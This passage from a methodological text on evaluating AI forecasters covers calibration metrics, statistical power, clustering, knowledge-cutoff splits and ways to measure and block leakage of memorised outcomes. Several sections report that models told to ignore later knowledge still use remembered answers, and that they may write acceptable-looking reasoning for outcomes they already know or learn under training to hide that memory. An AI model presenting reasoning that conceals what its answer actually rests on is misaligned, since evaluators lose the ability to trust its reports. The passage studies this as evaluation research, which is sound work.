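Resolution can't exceed uncertainty, so when the parts have different base rates, it is fairer to compare resolution as a share of uncertainty. A fall in that share doesn't prove that the model lacks knowledge, because the hidden events may have been harder for anyone to predict. The crowd's resolution on the same questions helps check this, as does a control model whose knowledge cutoff falls before both parts.

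Li and colleagues report the three terms for Claude Opus on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and on those that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward. Nearly all of the later questions came after the model's cutoff.

| | Earlier questions | Later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

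On the later questions, the raw score and calibration improved, but resolution fell from 21% of uncertainty to 16%, and skill fell from about 0.11 to 0.10. The 95% intervals for the two periods overlap for both reliability and resolution, so neither change is certain. Still, one would expect this pattern from a model that recognises fewer of the events and makes more cautious forecasts. The four Claude models' errors also became more alike, with an average correlation of 0.53 on the earlier questions and 0.75 on the later ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to all four models' forecasts moving towards the same base rates.

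A model that hedges completely gives every question the base rate, so like the noncommittal forecaster it is calibrated but useless. A safety system that blocked any action with more than a 5% chance of harm would never block anything if its forecaster gave every action 3%. Hedging also preserves calibration only when the forecaster knows roughly the right base rate. Past questions supply one for many prediction markets, but nobody has a comparable record for the fifty-year effects of a policy.

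### Calibration error in small samples

Many evaluations sum up calibration in a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, so that forecasts from 0% to 10% go into the first. In each bin $b$, with $n_b$ forecasts, the evaluator takes the gap between the average forecast $\bar{p}_b$ and the share of events that happened $\bar{o}_b$, and averages the gaps:

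$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{o}_b - \bar{p}_b \rvert$$

The careful forecaster's 80% and 20% forecasts were each off by 20 points on the hidden questions, so the ECE there was 0.20.

Like reliability, ECE does not measure how much a forecaster knows. In Yang and colleagues' results from 1,367 events, Meta's Llama 4 Scout had a lower ECE than the market (0.060 against 0.069) but a much worse Brier score (0.219 against 0.187). Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one model with different scoring rules as the reward and tested them on 965 held-out questions. The copies trained on the Brier score and on a logarithmic score had almost the same Brier score (0.1648 and 0.1653), but their ECEs were 0.057 and 0.043.

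Unlike the Brier score, ECE tends to come out too high in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of the thirty events in a bin a 70% chance, it is rare for exactly 70% of them to happen, and because ECE counts every gap as positive, these chance gaps never cancel. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly over ten bins, the expected ECE is about 0.02 with 3,000 independent questions and about 0.06 with 300. If the familiar part had 3,000 questions and the hidden part 300, this forecaster's expected ECE would be about three times higher on the hidden part, even though its calibration was the same on both.

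*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the overestimate can also differ between models, so it can distort a comparison even when both models answer the same questions. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) traces the size of the error to choices such as the number of bins and how the evaluator forms them. The usual remedy is a debiased estimator, which subtracts an estimate of the gap that chance alone would produce. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends it for testing whether a model is calibrated, because tests using the ordinary estimate reject well-calibrated models too often. The debiased figure can be slightly negative in small samples, which is harmless.

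Murphy's terms have the same weakness when an evaluator computes them from bins. In the 300-question example, chance inflates both reliability and resolution by roughly 0.005. The evaluator can remove much of this distortion by using the same bins on both parts and drawing random samples of the familiar part that are the same size as the hidden part.

### The smallest drop a split can detect

Suppose a split has 300 questions on each side, and the model's Brier score on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.25. This is realistic, since the intervals that Li and colleagues report imply values between about 0.20 and 0.27. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

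$$0.25\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{300}+\tfrac{1}{300}} \approx 0.0204.$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs the drop to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.057 here. The fall of 0.06 in the model's lead over the reference would be just large enough if that lead varies from question to question as much as the raw score does. Detecting a drop of 0.03 would take about 1,100 questions on each side.

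Questions are seldom independent, however. Metaculus asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm cases of a new strain of mpox before January 2025. If the outbreak spread, many of the answers would be "yes" together, and if it didn't, most would be "no". Fifteen such questions tell an evaluator less than fifteen unrelated ones. When questions come in clusters of $m$ and their scores have a correlation of $\rho$ within each cluster, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

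$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Five questions per event with a correlation of 0.25 double the variance, which raises the smallest detectable drop from 0.057 to about 0.081.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a standard error that corrects for correlation between related questions. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, it adds the product of their deviations from the average, so questions that go wrong together widen the interval. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the naive one. Metaculus instead gives each question in a linked group of $N$ a weight of $\log_2(N+1)/(N+1)$, so three linked questions count as one and a half. This weighting moved one bot in a Metaculus tournament from 13th place to 6th, because its three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms counted for less.

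Clusters in time are easier to overlook. A war or a market crash can upset forecasts on many subjects in the same month. If 300 hidden questions are spread evenly over six months, with 50 in each, a correlation of 0.02 within each month roughly doubles the variance of the estimate. Six clusters are also too few for the usual formulas. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) had only twelve clusters in its experiment on teams of agents. It used simulations to find the smallest detectable effects because simple formulas would have greatly overstated the experiment's power.

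Comparing the model with the crowd question by question can narrow the interval, because some of the variation comes from surprises that hurt both. If their scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.75, the smallest detectable drop in the crowd-anchored score is 0.040 with 300 independent questions on each side. Below a correlation of 0.5, anchoring to the crowd adds more noise than it removes. Asking the model the same question several times smooths its answers but doesn't increase the number of independent questions. Turtel and colleagues sampled five forecasts per question and kept all five together when they estimated uncertainty.

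A split that finds no significant drop limits how large the drop could be but doesn't rule one out. Suppose the measured drop is 0.01 with a standard error of 0.0204, so the 95% interval runs from an improvement of 0.03 to a drop of 0.05. The true drop could then be 0.04, which would erase two fifths of the model's 0.10 lead on the familiar part. If clustering doubles the variance, the interval extends to a drop of nearly 0.07.

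An evaluator who has to wait for answers must wait until enough questions have resolved. Bastani and colleagues found that ForecastBench needs around 50 days of a model's forecasts to estimate its performance reliably, and they keep new models off the main leaderboard until then. ForecastBench issues 500 questions every two weeks, so an evaluator with a smaller pool would probably need longer. Rankings can still change after 50 days. According to Dominus' summary of the analysis behind the rule, only about 70% of the models in the top quarter on market questions at that point stayed there. The rule was still in force in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described a preliminary leaderboard that leaves out market questions and admits models after about ten days, once 225 of their database questions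 have resolved. Neither 10 nor 50 days would be long enough for a hidden part made up of questions that take a year to resolve.

### What to report for any split

A single average over the hidden part can hide how a forecaster did on different kinds of question. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (2018) points out that forecasting tournaments often violate the assumptions behind the standard decomposition of the Brier score, because their questions are of very different kinds. Suppose the events in half of the questions happen 10% of the time, and those in the other half happen 90% of the time. A forecaster who knows only those two frequencies gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a skill of 0.64 against the overall base rate of 50%, but has zero skill against the base rate within each half.

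Splitting the results into strata, such as by kind of question or period, reveals this but leaves fewer questions in each. With 34 hidden questions and 300 familiar ones in a stratum, we can detect only drops of about 0.13 or more. Li and colleagues mark any category with fewer than 20 questions as only suggestive, including one where a Claude model scored a surprising 0.036 on ten entertainment questions.

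More strata also mean more false alarms. With ten independent strata and no real drop in any of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for all the comparisons an evaluator could have made, including those left out of the write-up. The correction can change the conclusion. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price, and the two best, one of them the superforecasters' median, beat it on an uncorrected test, but no entry did after correction.

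A report on any split should give:

- the reference forecast and its Brier score on each part, next to the model's score, the skill score and, where there is a crowd forecast, the crowd-anchored score;
- reliability and resolution for each part, from the same bins and similar numbers of questions;
- the number of questions and of clusters in each part, and how the evaluator defined a cluster;
- the estimated drop with a 95% interval that allows for clustering;
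- the smallest drop the split could have detected, worked out before anyone sees the results;
- the same results for each stratum, with the number of questions in it and a correction for the number of strata.

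## Splitting by date around a model's knowledge cutoff

A split by date uses questions that resolved before the model's knowledge cutoff as the familiar part and holds out the later ones. The held-out questions imitate the target questions, whose answers no model can have seen in training. The familiar part deliberately breaks the rule that an as-of date should fall after the cutoff, so that the evaluator can measure how much worse the model does when it can't recall answers.

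The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the date on which the model's knowledge ends, starting from the cutoff that the developer publishes.
2. Leave a buffer around that date and drop the questions that resolved inside it. In one of their tests, Zhang and Stadie kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the cutoff.
3. Decide whether each model gets its own cutoff or all the models share one pair of dates.
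4. Give every hidden question an as-of date after the cutoff. If a model's cutoff is in June, a question asked as of March that resolved in September isn't clean. The model hasn't read the outcome, but it may have read three months of news that a forecaster in March could not have seen.
5. Score both parts with the same measures, and anchor the scores to the crowd where there is one.

The third step involves a trade-off. Suppose one model's cutoff is April 2024 and another's is January 2025. With shared dates, the familiar part ends in April 2024 and the hidden part starts after January 2025. Both models answer the same questions, but the evaluator loses those from the nine months in between. With separate cutoffs, the evaluator keeps more questions but compares the models on different sets.

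*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that replays past forecasting questions, uses a separate cutoff for each model. It starts with 120 questions and drops those that opened before the model's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is August 2025, answered 69.2% of the full set correctly without search, and 52.7% of the remaining questions. Those percentages imply that 55 questions remained and that GPT-5.4 got 54 of the 65 dropped ones right, or 83%. The older GPT-4o kept 118 questions and scored 53.4% on them, so the two models' nearly equal scores come from very different sets. Chi and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's fall to memorised facts, but some of it may have another cause, because their filter also drops questions that opened before the cutoff and resolved after it.

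### Published cutoffs are approximate

GPT-4o's answer about the Biden–Xi meeting suggested that a model's knowledge can extend past its stated cutoff. A model's knowledge can also end before the cutoff. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) checked this for OLMo-2, an open model with a searchable training corpus. They collected the statements and minutes that the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee had released since 2000, chose up to three 14-word passages from each that appeared in no earlier document, and searched the corpus for exact matches.

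The search found 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and none of those released from 2023 onwards. The last match was the statement of 2 November 2022, a year before the model's documented cutoff. Coverage was also uneven before then, with 183 of 189 statements present but only 69 of 183 sets of minutes. OLMo-2's training data may still include news reports about later meetings, which an exact search would miss.

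Both kinds of error make the drop look smaller than it is. If the model's knowledge of a subject stops before the stated cutoff, the familiar part contains questions that the model had to forecast. If its knowledge runs past the cutoff, the hidden part contains questions that it could recall. The buffer should therefore cover both sides of the date.

Evaluators can also test a model's memory directly, as the finance researchers Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan do with a measure called Lookahead Propensity. In the version that Arunkumar and colleagues describe, the model sees only a firm's name, its ticker and a date. The probability that it answers anything other than "unknown" falls sharply for dates after its cutoff.

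Arunkumar and colleagues built a similar probe, in which a model is given a quarter and must judge whether US economic growth was above 2%. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing gives 0.5. Small models trained only on text from before a fixed date, which could not have contained most of the answers, still reached 0.64, apparently because they associate some eras with strong growth. Seven ordinary models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. The baseline for a probe should therefore be a model that cannot have memorized the answers, because comparing with chance would overstate what the tested model remembers.

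A probe shows only that a model could use a remembered outcome. Arunkumar and colleagues also added each model's reading of the Federal Reserve documents to a forecast of economic growth. Replacing a memory-free model with one that could have known the outcomes changed the forecast's error by anywhere from a 3.4% reduction to a 0.9% increase. Their test could have detected only improvements of about 9% or more.

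### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

As cutoffs get later, fewer resolved questions fall after them. Some evaluators have tried to work around this by telling the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this simulated ignorance and contrasts it with true ignorance, where the event happened after the model's training data ends. If the instruction worked, a model would score equally well under both.

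They tested nine models on questions from Metaculus tournaments between 2023 and 2025. The familiar questions resolved before the earliest of the nine cutoffs (April 2024), and the hidden ones resolved after the latest (January 2025). About 201 questions were familiar and 276 hidden. The total is 477 in their abstract and 470 in their description of the data, and it ranges from 474 to 477 for individual models because some requests failed. These differences are too small to affect the results.

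The experiment had a two-by-two design. Each prompt asked for a probability either directly or after reasoning, and either contained no date or told the model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Li, Wang and colleagues ran each model three times on each question in each condition and averaged the forecasts.

The date instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between familiar and hidden questions. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars so heavily. Also asking for reasoning changed little.

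The three models trained to reason at length had larger remaining gaps than the other six, although a language model that checked for later information found slightly fewer violations in their reasoning.

| | Three reasoning models | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining gap, direct answer | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Remaining gap, reasoning first | 0.097 | 0.067 |
| Reasoning free of visible later information | 98.8% | 98.2% |

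Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that training rewards these models both for following instructions and for being right, so they learn to write acceptable arguments for answers they already know. With only three such models, other explanations are possible. For example, all three have fairly late cutoffs, so their training data had more time to accumulate coverage of events before April 2024.

In one example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that it should not have known about. In a less convincing example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024, but someone with no knowledge of 2023 could well have given the same forecast.

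To check whether the hidden questions were simply harder, the researchers scored the Metaculus community's forecasts from the first two weeks of each question.

| Average Brier score | Familiar questions | Hidden questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community | 0.232 | 0.243 | 0.011 |
| Models | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The community found both sets about equally hard, with a difference of 0.011, which rules out difficulty as the main explanation. The models' difference of 0.13 seems to be the gap without the date instruction, although the paper labels it as a comparison under that instruction. It is much larger than the remaining gaps of 0.064 to 0.097, and 52% of 0.13 is about 0.07. The community's 0.011 should therefore be compared with about 0.07.

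The paper also shows why a buffer matters. One of its examples of true ignorance asks whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose stated cutoff is January 2025, answered 45%. Its reasoning cited a report of 25 November 2024 that a deal was close, so it had some knowledge of the events.

### Why honest forecasting also gets worse after the cutoff

The community's scores control for question difficulty but not for recency. People on Metaculus read the news every day, while a model's knowledge stops at its cutoff. A model that knows a lot about the world just before its cutoff may therefore forecast worse the further a question is from the cutoff, even if it has memorised no outcomes.

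Zhang and Stadie tested this with five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have been in its training data. They split each model's questions into earlier and later halves by resolution date and compared the crowd-anchored scores. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061. An evaluator who relied only on better scores for older questions would have wrongly identified leakage in all four.

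This conclusion depends on the published cutoffs being right. When Zhang and Stadie scored all five models over a common window of dates, the gaps shrank together, which would be an odd coincidence if some models had trained on text from after their published cutoffs. The shrinkage could also mean that part of each gap came from changes in the questions over time.

They also prove that a backtest's scores alone can't reveal how much leakage inflated them. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.14 on questions from before its cutoff. Its honest score, meaning what it would have scored using only legitimate information, could be 0.14 with no leakage, or 0.20 with leakage worth 0.06. The data would be identical, because the evaluator sees only the combined result. If the only assumptions are that leakage never hurts and that it stops at the cutoff, the inflation could be anything from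 0 to

$$1 - 0.14 = 0.86,$$

and scoring more questions doesn't narrow the range. An evaluator might add that an honest forecaster would do no worse than saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25. This reduces the upper limit to 0.11, but the lower limit is still zero.

By the same argument, a model can score equally well before and after its cutoff even when there is leakage. If the earlier questions were harder for it, its scores without leakage might be 0.20 before and 0.17 after. Leakage that lowered the first score by 0.03 would make the two equal.

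### How much a partial memory is worth

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome clearly to gain a lot from it. Zhang and Stadie model a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast $P_{\text{hon}}$ and the outcome $Y$, with weight $w$ between 0 and 1 on the outcome:

$$P = (1-w)P_{\text{hon}} + wY.$$

The forecast's error shrinks by a factor of $1-w$, so its Brier score falls from $b_0 = (P_{\text{hon}}-Y)^2$ to $(1-w)^2 b_0$. The saving from leakage is

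$$b_0 - (1-w)^2 b_0 = b_0\,w(2-w).$$

Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give 40% to an event that happened, so $b_0$ is 0.36. A memory with $w = 0.5$ moves the forecast to 70% and lowers the score to 0.09. This reduction of 0.27 is 75% of what full memorisation would achieve. With $w = 0.3$, the reduction is 51% of the maximum. If the model would have given 95% without the memory, even perfect recall would lower the score by only 0.0025. Leakage therefore helps most on surprising outcomes that the training data covered well. The formula leaves out memories that mislead the model, such as an early news report that turned out to be wrong.

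Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by planting leaks. They continued training two copies of Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, on the same 95 million tokens, treating April 2026 as the cutoff. Both copies read news-style documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before then. One copy's documents stated the outcomes and the other's had them removed, so both gained the same recent background but only the first gained the answers. Zhang and Stadie randomly assigned each of 988 questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

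With no documents, the two copies scored about the same. One document gave the leaked copy an advantage of about 0.01 in Brier score, 16 gave about 0.04, and 64 gave 0.063. With 64 documents, the advantage was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted the advantage to within the measurement error in four of the five difficulty groups at 16 documents and three of the five at 64. It overestimated the advantage for the hardest group, where the model moved less far towards the outcome. The planted documents also improved the copy without the answers by 0.036 over the original model on the same topics. This improvement is due to recency, so leakage is measured as the leaked copy's advantage over the copy without the answers.

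### Two ways to separate leakage from recency

Outside such an experiment, the evaluator needs some information about what the model's honest score would have been, and Zhang and Stadie describe two sources.

Regression discontinuity requires a known cutoff date. Accuracy based on general knowledge should decline gradually over time, while the advantage from memorised answers should end abruptly at the cutoff. The evaluator fits one curve to the scores before the cutoff and another to those after it, then measures the gap between them at the cutoff. Suppose a model averages 0.14 before the cutoff and 0.20 after, where lower is better, but the curves reach 0.165 and 0.185 at the cutoff. The estimated leakage at the cutoff is the gap of 0.02, and the other 0.04 of the difference in averages is gradual drift.

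This estimate applies only near the cutoff, since a model's memory of events from two years earlier could be stronger or weaker. It also assumes a sharp cutoff. Because articles about an event keep appearing long after it, training data often contains less about the last few months before the cutoff, and this makes the jump smaller. For a subject like central-bank documents in OLMo-2, the jump might be a year away from the stated date.

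Difference-in-differences uses a second model as a control, whose knowledge cutoff should fall before all the questions in both parts of the split. Any change in the control's score between the parts then comes from recency or the questions, and the evaluator subtracts this change from the change in the target model's score. Both models have to answer the same mix of questions.

| Brier score | Before the target's cutoff | After it | Change |
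|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Clean control | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The inflation from leakage is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, so the target's adjusted score on the familiar part is 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16. After this adjustment, the score still worsens by 0.04, from 0.16 to 0.20.

The adjustment doesn't change the prediction for the target questions, since adding 0.06 to the raw score and adding 0.04 to the adjusted score both give 0.20. But it separates the 0.02 that the model loses as soon as it has no answers to recall from the 0.04 that may grow as its knowledge ages or shrink if it can read the news. The adjusted score of 0.16 is also the right starting point for other splits, since a split by subject or difficulty can put leaked questions in either part.

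The control can be weaker than the target model, but its scores without leakage have to change by the same amount as the target's. A model too weak to benefit from recent knowledge might go from 0.24 to 0.25, and using it as the control would give an estimated inflation of 0.05 instead of 0.02. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the old GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control for Qwen3.5, the estimate rose to 0.055, although a better-matched control had shown no significant leakage.

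An inflation of 0.02 is also hard to detect. If the two models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.75 across questions, an evaluator needs about 1,200 independent questions on each side of the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Whether the cross-model evidence survives

Li, Wang and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that later questions might be harder by comparing models with different cutoffs. They took questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, after the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (September 2024) but before that of DeepSeek-V3.2 (January 2025). GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.204 on them and DeepSeek had 0.136. On questions whose answers neither model could have seen, the scores were similar, at 0.21 and 0.23.

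They attribute the difference of 0.068 to leakage and rule out recency because both models' knowledge cutoffs were one to three months from the questions. But the questions came after GPT-5.1's cutoff and before DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek could have known more about the background as well as the outcomes, which is the confusion that Zhang and Stadie describe.

With GPT-5.1 as the control, the same figures give a rough difference-in-differences estimate of 0.088. DeepSeek's score got worse by 0.094 between the two groups of questions (from 0.136 to 0.23), and GPT-5.1's by 0.006 (from 0.204 to 0.21). Recency could explain all of this only if crossing its own cutoff worsened DeepSeek's score by 0.088 more than moving further from its cutoff worsened GPT-5.1's. That is larger than any of the gaps that Zhang and Stadie found on clean questions, though they measured theirs relative to the crowd. So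 the figures still suggest that DeepSeek benefited from leakage, but they do not show that leakage accounts for the whole difference.

Several details weaken even the rough estimate. Li, Wang and colleagues give DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in their list of models and January 2025 in this comparison. If December is right, some of the quarter's questions may have resolved after the cutoff, which would make the leakage look smaller. Their rule for dividing the questions also puts none from that quarter in the main familiar or hidden part. They don't report the number of questions in the comparison or a confidence interval.

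They also report that each model's score gets sharply worse at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. The jumps come at different dates, so a general increase in question difficulty can't explain both. But these are quarterly averages, and a steep decline in genuine forecasting performance over three months would look much like a jump. A regression discontinuity analysis would need scores from closer to the cutoff.

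### Testing frontier models

Zhang and Stadie first checked that their method finds leakage where others have already documented it. They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems. For each model, the share of problems solved on the first attempt showed a significant jump at the model's own cutoff and at none of the other dates tested. The jump was 0.090 for GPT-4o and 0.095 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

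On forecasting questions, comparing DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with two control models showed no significant jump at any model's own cutoff. A separate difference-in-differences test of five models, with GPT-5 as the control, produced no estimate significantly above zero. The smallest detectable effects were between about 0.05 and 0.11, so a leak worth 0.02 would have gone unnoticed. Qwen3.5's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so both sides of the tested date might contain leaks, and equal leakage on both sides would cancel out.

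A more closely matched comparison did find a drop at the cutoff. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models made before the questions resolved, so these forecasts can't contain leaks. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's later answers to such questions with the original forecasts by two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

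This is the best evidence of leakage in a current model's forecasts, but it has weaknesses:

- Only 60 of the questions within 90 days of the cutoff came before it, against 339 after.
- The estimate assumes that the published cutoff is right to within about a month.
- Apparent jumps at dates where nothing should have happened were as large as 0.048.
- The comparison with unrelated control models gave only 0.034 for GPT-5.5, which was not significant.
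- Restricting the questions to those with lead times of 10 to 75 days raised the estimate to 0.108, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

Subtracting 0.078 from GPT-5.5's backtest results would probably overcorrect. In the experiment with planted leaks, the jump was 0.052 but the average inflation per question was only 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the leaked copy learned to lean towards "no", which hurt its forecasts after the cutoff. The jump included this damage as well as the gain from memory. Zhang and Stadie therefore describe the GPT-5.5 result as a sign of contamination at the cutoff and don't use it to correct the model's overall score.

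### Enforcing ignorance by checking claims

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) proposes TimeSPEC, which tries to prevent leakage by checking the dates of the claims a model makes. The model first searches for pages from before the as-of date and writes a forecast with its reasons. A second stage splits the reasons into single claims and looks up when each became public. If any became public too late, the model searches again and writes new reasons. A final stage produces the forecast using only the question and the approved claims.

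Leakage is measured as the share of the reasoning behind a forecast that rests on later information, with each claim weighted by how much it moves the forecast. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 on 1,942 questions that resolved before its cutoff.

| Method | Share of reasoning that leaked | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 5.2% | 0.195 |
| Date instruction and self-review | 1.6% | 0.201 |
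| Date-filtered search | 13.1% | 0.146 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 0.161 |

Date-filtered search gave the best score and the most leakage. On 827 questions that resolved after the cutoff, the model had no answers to remember, but search alone still produced 16.7% leakage through the pages it retrieved.

Checking lowered scores on some tasks more than others. On a task that amounted to ranking companies' share returns over the six months from December 2019, Qwen3.5 scored 0.704 with only a date instruction and 0.613 with TimeSPEC, where random ordering would score 0.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of memorized information about the pandemic. Scores for predicting US Supreme Court decisions barely changed, at 0.815 and 0.818, presumably because older cases and legal arguments already supply most of the useful evidence.

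TimeSPEC can check only the claims a model writes down. A remembered outcome can still influence which true, properly dated claims the model includes, and *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that reasoning with no visible violations was associated with better scores on familiar questions. The ranking score of 0.613 may therefore partly reflect memory of the pandemic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method blocks leaked knowledge but does not remove it from the model.

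In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) instead try to train the model to avoid evidence from after the as-of date. For each training question, the model writes several answers, each with a list of dated evidence. If any answer in the group uses later evidence, the reward for all of them depends only on how few such claims they contain. If none does, the reward depends mainly on accuracy. Across two Qwen models and the same kinds of task, leakage fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Performance improved by 6–13% on tasks with good early evidence and held steady on the others.

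However, the model may have memorised the outcomes of its training questions, so it could earn the full accuracy reward by recalling an answer and supporting it with acceptable evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models do this. A lower rate of visible leakage can't show whether the training taught the model to forecast from early evidence or to hide what it remembers.

### The drop that remains

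Researchers measured a decline in accuracy over time before they could separate its causes. Dai and colleagues tested models on Daily Oracle's questions from January 2020 to December 2024. On average, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions.

The decline was often steeper after a model's cutoff. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by an average of 4.2% a year before its cutoff and 18.5% a year after it. But its accuracy on true-or-false questions fell faster before the cutoff (5.8% a year) than after it (2.0%). All the models' accuracy also began to fall faster around September 2021, although their cutoffs differed. Dai and colleagues suggest that training datasets contain more text from before that date.

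Giving the models recent news articles helped but didn't stop the decline. Even when the models could read the article from which a question came, most still did somewhat worse on newer questions, though accuracy was close to 90%. Memory of the answers can't fully explain this decline, since the article contained the answer. Dai and colleagues think the models' grasp of language and events had become outdated. Refusals also contributed, because Mixtral declined to answer 14% to 28% of the questions when it was given no articles, and they counted each refusal as wrong.

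These results don't isolate the honest decline, because Daily Oracle has no crowd forecasts to control for difficulty, and its questions have the flaws already described. Later studies give cleaner figures, but their estimates of the decline differ. GPT-5.1's Brier score was only 0.006 worse on later questions than on those from the first three months after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie's clean questions showed crowd-anchored gaps of up to 0.061 between the earlier and later halves. The first figure has no confidence interval or adjustment for difficulty, and the second may partly reflect changes in the questions.

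Search can recover some of the lost accuracy. After removing questions that opened before each model's cutoff, Chi and colleagues found that average accuracy was 58.7% without search, 68.8% when models could read articles from before the halfway point of the question's life, and 74.7% when they could read articles up to the day before resolution. Part of the genuine drop therefore comes from missing news, and a date split that tests models without search will overstate the drop for a forecaster that can look things up. For a question about the distant future, search can still update what the model knows about the present, but the articles from close to resolution, which gave the highest accuracy here, do not exist yet.

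## Holding out a whole subject area

Splitting questions by date withholds the answers, but a model that has read years of election coverage still knows the subject when it forecasts an election held after its cutoff. Many target questions concern subjects on which nobody has ever scored a forecast, so results on a date split are poor evidence of how well a model will forecast them. A leave-one-domain-out split imitates this unfamiliarity by withholding each subject area in turn.

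### The procedure with six areas

Suppose the pool covers politics, geopolitics, finance, technology, sports and entertainment. The easiest thing to fit is a recalibration, a formula that corrects the model's stated probabilities without changing the model. A common version turns a stated probability $p$ into a corrected one $p^*$ with two parameters:

$$\text{logit}(p^*) = a + b\,\text{logit}(p), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

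A slope $b$ above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and a slope below 1 pulls them towards it. The intercept $a$ raises or lowers them all. The evaluator then works through six steps:

1. Write a rule that assigns each question to exactly one area, before scoring anything.
2. Group questions about the same event, and never let a group straddle the fitted and the hidden part.
3. Fit $a$ and $b$ on five areas, giving each area equal weight so that the largest one doesn't decide the result.
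4. Apply the correction unchanged to the sixth area, and record the Brier score, reliability and resolution.
5. Fit $a$ and $b$ again using only questions from the sixth area, and compare the two corrections with each other and with the uncorrected forecasts.
6. Repeat with each area left out in turn, and report the worst area beside the mean.

Grouping questions by event matters because one event often produces several questions. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for forecasting agents, takes 3,965 training forecasts from 1,028 events and tests on 230 other events. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents by reinforcement learning, also keeps training and test events separate. In a subject split, questions about one event can fall in different areas. A tariff on Indian imports, for example, can prompt a geopolitics question about whether Washington will suspend it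 and a finance question about the rupee. The evaluator can put the whole group in one area or drop it from the fit. A question left on the wrong side of the split does little harm when the fit has only two parameters, but a model that trains on the finance question may learn the outcome of the geopolitics one.

The comparison in step 5 measures how much performance drops without experience of the subject. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluator divides the sixth area into parts by event, fits on all but one part, scores that part, and repeats this for each part. Scoring the inside fit on the same questions that produced it would make it look too good.

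A correction fitted on one subject can make forecasts on another substantially worse. According to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of prediction-market prices, the right slope for political markets is about 1.83 in one illustration, while for sports markets with less than a week to run it is only 0.90 to 1.10. A correction fitted on politics with an intercept of zero would turn a sports price of 70% into about 82%, although 70% was roughly right. This adds about 0.016 to the expected Brier score on such questions. The comparison should therefore include the uncorrected forecasts, which would have scored better here.

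A correction can work on average and still fail in one subject area. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) applied the procedure to eight kinds of survey question, each time fitting one parameter on seven kinds and testing on the eighth. The fitted value was the same in seven of the eight runs. Exact agreement was 62% overall, but 88% for questions about agreement and 33% for questions about importance. These were survey ratings, not forecasts, and each kind had only about nine items.

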